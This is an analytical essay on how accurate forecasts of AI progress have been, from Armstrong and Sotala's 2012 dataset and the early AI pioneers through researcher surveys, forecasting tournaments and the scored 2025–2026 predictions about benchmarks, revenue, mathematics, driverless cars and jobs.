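Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public version of the data doesn't divide people into experts and non-experts. Its "expert authority" column instead records how the forecaster arrived at the date. A mark in this column seems to mean either that an expert gave an opinion without further reasons, or that a non-expert relied on what experts said. The mark appears on 62 forecasts and is absent from 33. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that there had been a mistake.

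Experts who gave reasons, such as the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel, therefore counted as non-experts. Journalists who relied on experts counted as experts, including Brad Darrach, who wrote the disputed *Life* article about Minsky. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and two others appeared in both groups because they had explained their dates on some occasions but not on others.

Grace found only about ten obviously misplaced entries, though another thirty or so were doubtful for other reasons. Experts and non-experts may therefore still give similar dates, but the 2012 comparison is now only weak evidence that they do.

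Armstrong then counted the forecasts again, using four groups that AI Impacts had defined by people's work. Two of the groups are researchers in artificial general intelligence (AGI), who explicitly aim to build machines with general abilities, and all other AI researchers.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
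| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different, but they are very small. The percentages are consistent with group sizes of 13, 22, 15 and 8. If those sizes are right, the first column represents 7 out of 13 AGI researchers and 6 out of 22 other AI researchers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI Impacts found some further support for the more general impression that AGI researchers expect human-level AI sooner. Among forecasts made since 2000, their median date was 18 years earlier than that of other AI researchers.

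Even a real difference wouldn't show who was right. AGI researchers may know something that others don't, but people who already think human-level AI is close also have more reason to work on it. The table does show that specialists disagreed, since nearly as many ordinary AI researchers put human-level AI more than 75 years away as put it 10 to 25 years away.

### Whether AI is always twenty years away

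According to an old joke, AI is always twenty years away. The cynical explanation is that a forecast of twenty years makes a researcher's work sound important but won't be proved wrong during their career.

The 2012 data give this some support. The most popular ten-year range was 16 to 25 years, but it contained only about a third of the forecasts, and Armstrong and Sotala called the evidence weak. The evidence also doesn't show the forecasters' motives. A person who honestly thinks that AI needs a lot more work, but not a century of it, might well say twenty years.

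The joke that AI is always the same number of years away implies that the predicted wait doesn't change over time. To test this, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, cleaned up the data by removing duplicates, survey summaries, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't really about general AI. It also added a few missing forecasts, which left 65. The predicted waits were about equally long in forecasts from before and after 2000, and the correlation between the year of a forecast and the length of the wait was only 0.13. This fits the joke, but most of the forecasts came from the last ten or twenty years of the period, so there had been little time for the predicted wait to change.

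If the wait really did stay constant, that would be some evidence that forecasters weren't learning from events. Every year without AI should apparently either bring the date a year closer or make the forecaster push it back. But AI Impacts notes that a reasonable person's expectations can look the same after time has passed. The simplest case is someone who thinks there is a fixed chance $h$ of success each year. The median wait $n$ then satisfies

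$$(1-h)^n = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If the chance $h$ of human-level AI arriving in any given year is 3.4%, the median wait $n$ is about 20 years. After 20 years without it, the median remaining wait is still about 20 years, because the yearly chance has not changed. At that rate, there was a 14% chance of getting from 1956 to 2012 without human-level AI. That outcome is unlikely but plausible, though it should have made anyone who had used this rate since 1956 wonder whether 3.4% was too high.

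It may also be too early to call some of the forecasters wrong. People who said between 2005 and 2012 that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away were predicting it for 2021 to 2037. Most of those dates haven't arrived, and AI can now do much of what people in 2012 thought human-level AI would require. A forecast of twenty years made in 2012 may turn out to have been good, even though the same forecast made in 1960 was clearly wrong.

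### The Maes-Garreau law

Another cynical theory is that forecasters predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the forecasts. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which they considered too few to support the law. A rough calculation supports their conclusion. If the 55 dates were spread evenly from thirty years before expected death to thirty years after, nine or ten would fall in that window by chance.

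The cleaned data support the same conclusion. If the law were true, young forecasters would predict long waits and old ones short waits, but AI Impacts found a practically zero correlation (−0.017) between age and predicted wait. A few forecasts for the very distant future could be hiding a moderate relationship, because such outliers strongly affect a correlation. Still, two quite different tests found no support for the law, so there seems to be no good reason to keep citing it as an established fact about AI forecasters.

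### Why failed forecasts are a misleading sample

Armstrong and Sotala also compared the 15 forecasts that had already failed with the whole collection. They saw an "uncanny similarity" in how far ahead people had been forecasting, and inferred that recent forecasts probably had the same errors as the failed ones.

The inference doesn't work because the forecasts that have failed by a given date are not a fair sample of those made. AI Impacts explains this with an invented example in which people's forecasting habits never change. Every ten years from 1980 to 2010, one person forecasts that AI will arrive in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. At the end of 2010, AI hasn't arrived.

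| Year of forecast | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| 1990 | Failed | Failed | Pending |
| 2000 | Failed | Pending | Pending |
| 2010 | Pending | Pending | Pending |
| Total failed | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total made | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The failed forecasts predicted an average wait of 17 years for AI, compared with 20 years for all the forecasts. Their average is lower because forecasts of shorter waits fail sooner, not because forecasters in 1980 predicted shorter waits than those in 2010.

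The two distributions would match only if the later forecasters behaved differently from the earlier ones. For example, suppose nine people made forecasts in 2010 instead of three, and six said ten years, three said twenty and nobody said thirty. The totals would then be 9, 6 and 3, the same proportions as among the failed forecasts. A match is therefore a sign that forecasting habits have changed, roughly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

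The distortion would be small if the forecasts had been made a century apart, because the predicted dates of nearly all the earlier ones would have passed. In the real data, the typical forecast is for about twenty years ahead, and the typical gap between forecasts is also about twenty years.

Fifteen forecasts are too few for the match to mean much in either direction. If 35% of all forecasts fell 16 to 25 years ahead, a random sample of 15 could easily have anywhere from about 10% to 60% in that range. AI Impacts' direct comparison of forecasts from before and after 2000 is better evidence, and it suggests that forecasting habits didn't change much between those periods.

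All six forecasts from before 1980 predicted a wait shorter than the 30-year median. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of this would be $(1/2)^6$, or 1.6%. The true figure is probably higher because the early forecasters influenced each other; Minsky, for instance, wrote that he believed Simon shared his optimism. The computer scientists surveyed in 1972 were also much more cautious than these forecasters, so the finding applies mainly to people who chose to publish dates.

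### Who is in the sample

The cleaned data still depend on where people looked. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts by origin and found that about 70% came from three sources. Five were from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who knew each other through mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. (Muehlhauser counts 29 others, but this must be a slip for 19, since the total is 65.)

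Kruel's interviewees were quite varied and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and a historian. But more than a third of the data came from one person's questions over two years. The collection has only three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec, and these are too few to show much about how opinion developed over those two decades.

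The collectors also belonged to the same circles as many of the forecasters. MIRI created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was one of the 1990s futurists. Muehlhauser suspects that people with contacts in machine learning would have found a fairly different set of forecasts.

Even a perfect search for published forecasts would miss people who had an opinion but didn't publish it. To check whether this skews the record, AI Impacts compared the public forecasts with seven surveys of similar kinds of people. In three of the surveys, the median date was 7 to 23 years later than in the public forecasts, and in the other four it was about the same. The categories are rough, and some of Kruel's interviews appear in both groups. Still, one would expect this pattern if people who predict early dates are more likely to publish them.

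Two of the original findings still hold after all these corrections. Informed people disagreed by many decades, so most of them must have been badly wrong. Dates 10 to 25 years ahead were also popular, at least among AGI researchers and futurists. Both findings are good reasons to give any single person's date a wide margin of error. The data don't show that experts know no more than the public about when human-level AI will arrive, or that forecasters choose dates to suit their careers.

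### How accurate other long-range forecasts have been

The failure of early AI forecasts would be less remarkable if people forecast everything else just as badly. In 2019 Open Philanthropy looked for evidence about forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from it. Most of the old exercises were vague, lacked probabilities, and gave forecasters little incentive to be accurate. The organisers rarely planned to check the results or had several people or methods compete on the same questions.

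Open Philanthropy commissioned the Mullins study of 2018 and then found serious problems with it. One was that it scored every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast, for example, described the antennas that three deep-space communication stations would be using in 1985. Mullins marked it wrong by 13 years because the description had already been true in 1972.

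Differences in scoring probably explain much of the disagreement between studies. Fye and colleagues counted a technology forecast as correct only if the event happened near the predicted year, within the 30% margin that Mullins also used. Only 14% of forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead met this standard. Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) counted a forecast as correct if what it predicted existed by the deadline, however early it came, and reported an average accuracy of 76%.

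Kott and Perconti, both of the US Army Research Laboratory, took 81 forecasts for 2020 from 1990s works by five authors, including an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged the forecasts, giving partial credit where necessary. The scientists counted a forecast as true if any country had a tested system, a product on sale or even an experimental system in use, even if the technology was not widespread.

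This was generous, though the researchers were strict in other ways. They deleted the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became a flat prediction. They also published in 2018, two years before the deadline, so some forecasts they counted as failures could still have come true. Their biggest omission, which they acknowledge, was important technologies that nobody had forecast.

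Forecasts about gathering and processing information scored 87%, compared with 65% for weapons, vehicles and protection. The gap is probably real, but part of it comes from how the researchers compiled the list. Their worst category, weapons fired at visible targets, scored 50% on only nine forecasts. Some forecasters expected laser weapons and electromagnetic guns by 2020 and another said there would be none, so four of the nine forecasts form two pairs of near opposites, and each pair scores about 50% whatever happens.

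Albright had found a similar pattern in Kahn and Wiener's forecasts for 2000, with fewer than half correct outside computers and communication. Albright's panel used a tougher standard. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), the judges rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and a forecast counted as accurate only if its average rating was 2 or lower. A rating of 3 meant "Not Yet", so a forecast that most judges thought was merely early would not count as accurate.

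The RAND Corporation's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) is one of the most famous forecasting exercises and one of the hardest to score. Its 82 experts used the Delphi method to forecast developments in medicine, space, AI, weather control and other fields. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), RAND said that many of the predictions had come true and gave artificial organs as an example, but examples of successes don't show what share of the predictions came true. RAND had also published a critique of its own method, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

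The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts about politics and economics that give better evidence on whether expertise helps. In the figures that Open Philanthropy reprints, the probabilities stated by experts and non-experts were both off by about 15 percentage points on average for questions one or two years ahead. For questions mostly three to five years ahead, experts were off by about 16 points and non-experts by about 14. Experts were slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but only on the shorter-range questions.

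Evidence from another field gives some support to Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion about experts, though their own data can't support it. Tetlock's figures also count against the common claim that forecasting becomes hopeless after five years, since accuracy hardly fell. But they provide very little evidence about forecasts twenty or thirty years ahead.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to score predictions from the nonfiction of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted people who had thought about future technology but were famous for something else. Most studies of futurists start with people who are famous for their predictions, which makes futurists look either prophetic or ridiculous.

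Arb searched 475 files, covering about a third of what the three had written outside fiction. It rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (not suggested by any existing trend). In the table, "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5. The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead and leaves out ambiguous ones.

| Writer | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult |
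|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars. He also wrongly expected cars and trucks to hover a foot or two above the ground. Clarke predicted in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983.

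Counting the ambiguous predictions as wrong lowers the overall figures to 35%, 40% and 28%. The lack of a clear date for most of the predictions is a bigger problem. Arb gave these predictions the average time span of the same writer's dated ones, so it may have judged them by deadlines the writers never had in mind. Choosing three famous novelists may not remove the selection effect, because a writer whose imagined future soon looked silly was perhaps less likely to stay famous.

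Karnofsky concludes that people often get 40 to 50% of their interesting long-range predictions right, and that their usual mistake is stating them too confidently. He had a stake in this conclusion, since he was arguing that people should take forecasts of advanced AI seriously. But it is useful to separate accuracy from confidence, because a reader in 1967 who read Kahn and Wiener's "very likely" as "about even" would have been well informed.

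### Whether AI forecasts were unusually bad

On a simple count, the early AI forecasts did much worse than this. None of the six dated forecasts of human-level or more intelligent machines that Simon, Minsky and Good made between 1959 and 1970 came true on time. Of Simon's four predictions for 1967, at most one did, the one about music. The forecasts for the six products that Firschein and colleagues asked about in 1973 did somewhat better, scoring two out of six if each of the two partial successes counts as half. The total is at most three out of 16, or 19%.

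The comparison is unfair to the AI forecasters in two ways. Later writers quote Simon's and Minsky's forecasts largely because they failed, whereas Kott and Perconti and Arb tried to score every suitable forecast they could find. Human-level AI is also far harder to build than a guided mortar round or a phone with a screen. The forecasts about products are the closest match to the other studies, and their score of about a third is similar to Heinlein's, but six forecasts are too few to estimate the true rate precisely.

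AI is a computing technology, and forecasts about computing have generally been more accurate than other forecasts, so it is a little surprising that forecasts about AI were no more accurate than average, and probably less.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) suggests that most AI forecasters chose targets that were too vague. It contrasts their forecasts with one made in 1995 by the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997.

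Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because Simon's 1957 target was just as precise and he was wrong by thirty years. Russell and Norvig had the advantage of thirty years of ratings to extrapolate, and they needed to look only two years ahead. Albright likewise thought the computing forecasts of 1967 succeeded because computers were already visibly getting cheaper and more powerful. Early AI forecasters had no such trend for translation, conversation or general intelligence, and nobody could measure how far a program that proved theorems in logic was from being able to do "any work that a man can do".

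This suggests comparing the early AI forecasts with others that predicted large achievements without a measured trend to support them. Clarke's forecast of robots all over Mars and Heinlein's forecast of space travel failed in much the same way. Nobody has scored enough such forecasts to say whether the AI forecasts were worse.

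## Surveys and scored forecasts, 2016–2026

Forecasters in the 1950s and 1960s mostly set their dates too early and seldom said how sure they were. Since 2016, researchers have collected thousands of AI forecasts with probabilities and, in most cases, a rule fixed in advance for judging whether the forecast came true. Many of these forecasts set dates that were too late. AI reached some test scores and famous mathematical results years before most forecasters expected. But forecasts about driverless cars and the replacement of whole professions still usually set dates that are too early.

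### Researchers' forecasts of 32 milestones

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed people who had published at the two main machine learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 people in 2016, and 352 (21%) replied. The respondents estimated when 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, would become feasible for AI. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could build an AI to do it within a year if it chose to.

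Six and a half years later, Levermore (2023) judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones. The median answers implied about nine, and their Brier score was 0.21. The researchers got the pace about right on average, since they would have scored worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to arrive 1.5 times sooner (0.29).

The experts were much worse at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who gave every milestone the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the experts. Levermore tested this by shuffling the forecasts among the milestones, which gave a worse score of 0.31. But he tried only one shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. He also rounded most of the experts' probabilities down, which was a little unfair to them. Still, he had recorded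 six of the ten milestones that AI reached as only 10% likely. Most of them involved language or code, such as writing simple Python programs. The overdue milestones were mainly games and physical tasks, including laundry and the video game Angry Birds.

The verdict also depends on who grades the forecasts. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, counted only milestones that somebody had publicly achieved by January 2022. They found two, while the 2016 answers implied about four, though the difference could be due to chance. One of the two was beating professional testers at every Atari game, which Levermore, writing a year later, marked as not yet reached.

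In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts asked 738 researchers the same questions. The blogger Scott Alexander compared the two surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, the 2016 dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. He also counted nine milestones that arrived before the date predicted in the 2022 survey and none that arrived after it.

The nine-to-nothing result exaggerates the failure. Alexander was writing in 2023, and the earliest date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no forecast could yet have proved too early. Eight of the nine milestones, however, arrived before the date by which the researchers had given them even a 10% chance, which is stronger evidence of error. Some had happened before the survey. A program beat top poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027. They may have assumed that a question about something so familiar must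 refer to a harder task. That would not explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey, which they had expected to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suggests that people choose a number of years to match how hard a task sounds, whatever the date. If people always say "six years" for a medium-sounding task and AI manages it in 2023, the forecast made in 2016 is off by only one year, while the same forecast made in 2022 is off by five. His figures partly support this. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, whereas it would have moved six if people had repeated their old numbers. Some of the 2016 panel's apparent foresight was therefore probably luck.

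### Dates for human-level AI

Respondents to the same surveys also estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a demanding version of human-level AI. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues gave their new respondents a lower bar of more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
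| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

None of these dates has arrived, but they have not kept moving back, contrary to the joke that AI is always the same distance away. The predicted year hardly changed from 2016 to 2022, as one would expect if respondents saw no reason to change their minds. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) describes the wait as eight years shorter than in 2016, but six of those years were just the time between the two surveys. The date moved much more a year later, after ChatGPT's release, when *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reported a date 13 years earlier than the previous survey had.

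The dates deserve little trust, because small changes in wording moved them so much. When Grace and colleagues described the goal as automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date moved from 45 years away to 122. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. People also gave inconsistent answers about particular milestones. According to Levermore, researchers asked when an AI-written top-forty hit would have a 50% chance of happening gave a median of ten years, but others asked for the chance of such a hit within ten years gave a median of 27.5%.

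Predicted dates have also been unsteady on websites that let people update their forecasts. Metaculus combines many people's forecasts and gives more weight to those with good records. One of its questions is when an AI will be able to pass a Turing test and several other exams. Alexander reports that the predicted date fell from 2055 to 2033 after the language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, rose again, and then dropped sharply in April 2022. He found that even some of the site's best forecasters thought these swings made little sense.

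### Tournaments with fixed questions

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress, which ran on Metaculus with prize money for accuracy. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. Each forecast was a probability distribution over possible values. If forecasters are unbiased, the true values should fall evenly across those distributions, with as many near the top as near the bottom.

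They did for all the questions together, but AI improved faster than forecast on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, while computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than forecast. Economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly below the forecasts, but chance could explain the difference.

As Prieto points out, some of the slower measures have little to do with AI. One was the power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. The forecasts also weren't very accurate. Their average score was 0.70, compared with the site's average of 2.17 for similar questions. A forecast that treats every value in the range as equally likely scores zero.

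The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 shows more clearly who was surprised. Its 169 participants included experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which now have known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened in AI.

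| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad question alone, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.95 and the experts' about 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. But the four results are not independent, because they all followed from the rapid improvement of language models. Like Simon's failures, they are better treated as one large error about the pace of progress, which Simon overestimated and these forecasters underestimated.

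The participants expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 than the machines did (the superforecasters' median was 32 times too high, the experts' 60 times), so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. Expecting little change therefore scored well on many questions. It also tends to work in world affairs, where superforecasters mostly made their reputations, and this may be why AI surprised them more than it surprised the experts.

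### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for the coming year from 421 people. Most of them had heard of the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. They expected unusually fast progress, and half of them thought machines would surpass people at every task by 2030. The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes.

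| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
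| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though respondents who answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model had an advantage. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (AI Digest, 2025) notes that the announcement came part-way through the survey, and it raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. On three questions about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were, the median probabilities were 60%, 65% and 30%. OpenAI raised all three, so the Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

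The revenue error is the most surprising, because people who expected human-level machines very soon still underestimated how much money AI companies would make in the next twelve months. The starting value was out of date, since revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But even a forecaster who knew this and expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19 billion.

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) extended the comparison to October 2026, with much of its material taken from LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. LEAP's *Wave 2* survey (2025) had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026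 and 97% in 2030, but the score had reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He estimates that things the leaders said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months, up to three times as long as predicted. Simon's chess forecast took four times as long as he allowed to come true, so the leaders' record is a modest improvement.

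Todd's conclusion about recent forecasts is probably right, but his comparison makes it look more certain than it is. He chose which forecasts to include, and he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so a finding that others underestimated progress suits him. He also scored some forecasts two months before their deadline, when they could already have proved too low but not yet too high. His own revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out much too high. To his credit, he lists his misses, including several where he was not bullish enough.

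Some enthusiasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026) quotes the *AI 2027* team's finding that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Todd puts the figure at 70–90% by 2026. But the scenario underestimated sales, giving the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

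### Mathematics

Researchers expected AI to reach mathematical milestones later than almost any others. In the 2016 survey, they gave AI a 50% chance of routinely devising and proving theorems fit for top journals within about 43 years. In the 2023 survey, that estimate fell to 22 years, and the estimate for solving a famous unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was 27 years, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

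AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the next survey, from the end of 2024. Todd reports that its median date for solving such a problem was about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026. The researchers had expected a wait of about 30 years and it took less than two, which is a proportionally larger error than any of Simon's.

These researchers gave a median date, so they presumably allowed some chance of an early success, as did the LEAP experts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), those experts gave a 60% chance in the autumn of 2025 that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly over the period, that is only about 4% a year. Todd gave 7% for an AI solution by the end of 2027. He explains that he expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and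 having new ideas.

Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the advance, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the industry, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

### Radiologists, cars and jobs

The old kind of error persists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. According to Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, there were still too few radiologists in 2025, and they used AI mainly as an aid.

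Hinton's remark combined a forecast about reading images with advice to stop training radiologists. The forecast was partly right, since programs can now match radiologists on some kinds of scan. But the advice made sense only if reading images was nearly the whole job, and radiologists also decide which scans to order, carry out procedures and talk to other doctors. A medical school that followed the advice in 2016 would have made the shortage of radiologists worse. Simon had at least distinguished between what machines could do and which jobs people would keep.

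Forecasts about driverless cars failed more clearly. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla opened its first small taxi service in June 2025, with a company employee in each car. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had been carrying passengers without a driver in parts of Phoenix since 2020, but took years to expand to other cities. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were more cautious than Musk, predicting that AI would be able to drive a truck better than a person by about 2027.

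Employment forecasts have been no more accurate. In 2020 the World Economic Forum expected machines to displace 85 million jobs by 2025 and help create 97 million. Intelligibberish finds that neither happened on that scale. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Keenable lists this as a miss, though whether it was one depends on whose code is counted.

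Keenable collected 29 forecasts that had not come true by their deadlines, each from a different person. The 12 from 2016 to 2025 were mostly about cars, jobs, AI agents and human-level AI. Because the collection contains only failures, it can't show how often such forecasts fail, but it does suggest which subjects they fail on, none of which is much like a benchmark.

### A sceptic's record

Few people have checked the sceptics' claims as carefully. Luu looked at Ed Zitron because he was the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had come across. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that it, Google and Microsoft were forcing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow. Luu compares these claims with the companies' accounts. In 2025 revenue grew by 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent company and 17% at Microsoft, and it grew faster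 at all three in the first half of 2026.

Luu thinks Zitron's reasoning was worse than the forecast. As evidence that Meta was dying, Zitron cited an outside firm's estimate that Facebook was losing users. Luu considers such estimates very unreliable, and Meta's own figures show no lasting decline. According to the Pixel Envy blog post *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, the rest of Luu's review finds one wrong prediction after another.

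Luu concedes that somebody could say Meta is dying but hasn't died yet. Bellman joked in 1958 that optimists are safe because they can always ask for more time. A sceptic who predicts a collapse without giving a date can also ask for more time.

Zitron's record is weak evidence about sceptics in general, because the claims that Luu examines in most detail concern company finances, not what AI can do, and one very angry commentator is not a fair sample. Sceptics who doubted that AI would quickly transform the whole economy have done much better. Todd, who is not a sceptic, agrees that AI had no large effects on economic output or employment by October 2026, as he had predicted.

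### Why the errors now go both ways

This is partly because most of these forecasts looked only a few years ahead. Simon had no trend to extend when he predicted that a computer would become chess champion, but someone forecasting next year's benchmark score can start from last year's. That works well while the trend holds, but produces forecasts that are too low when it speeds up. Todd says this happened to him. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmarks move. A rise from 2% to 4% is usually as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so people who expect a score of 10% to rise only to 12% will guess too low.

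But short horizons can't be the whole explanation. Musk was much too early even though he looked only a year ahead, and the researchers who forecast mathematics 30 years ahead were much too late. In the Metaculus tournament, forecasts for about two years ahead did no worse than those for less than a year ahead.

The choice of what to measure seems to matter more. A company can raise a benchmark score with a better model alone, and it has good reason to aim for the tests that everyone watches. Putting a million robotaxis on the road also takes factories, regulatory approval, willing passengers and very few mistakes. Bar-Hillel's complaint that the last 20% of translation would take most of the effort applies well to driving. In 1973 the forecasts that failed worst were about machines that had to handle ordinary language. Since 2016 language has been the main area where AI has advanced faster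 than forecast, while robots have mostly arrived later than forecast.

Revenue doesn't fit this explanation, because it is an economic measure and almost everybody underestimated it. This may be because customers will pay for an assistant that does part of their work long before any machine can do all of it. Revenue can therefore grow quickly while employment changes little.

The choice of questions and graders also affects the results. Tournament organisers fix the questions before anyone knows the answers, so the Metaculus and Persuasion Tournament results deserve more weight than Todd's review or Keenable's list. But organisers still decide what to ask, and the AI Digest's survey had five questions about benchmarks and none about driverless cars.

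Forecasters who grade themselves, as Kurzweil did when he claimed to be 86% right, have a more obvious conflict of interest. The State of AI Report (2026) counts as correct its own prediction that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. It bases this on a Chinese model coming first on one leaderboard for web development, which it acknowledges was not an overall lead. A stricter grader might have given half marks. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) asked two AI models whether AI could yet produce an excellent ten-hour text adventure game from a one-paragraph prompt, and both answered that it couldn't. Using AI models as graders may reduce the forecaster's own bias, but the companies that make the models also have an interest in the answer.

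### Whether AI forecasts always promise too much

AI forecasts are not always too optimistic. Since 2016, the olympiad result, the Navier–Stokes solution, the FrontierMath scores and the AI companies' revenue have all come sooner than most forecasters had predicted on record.

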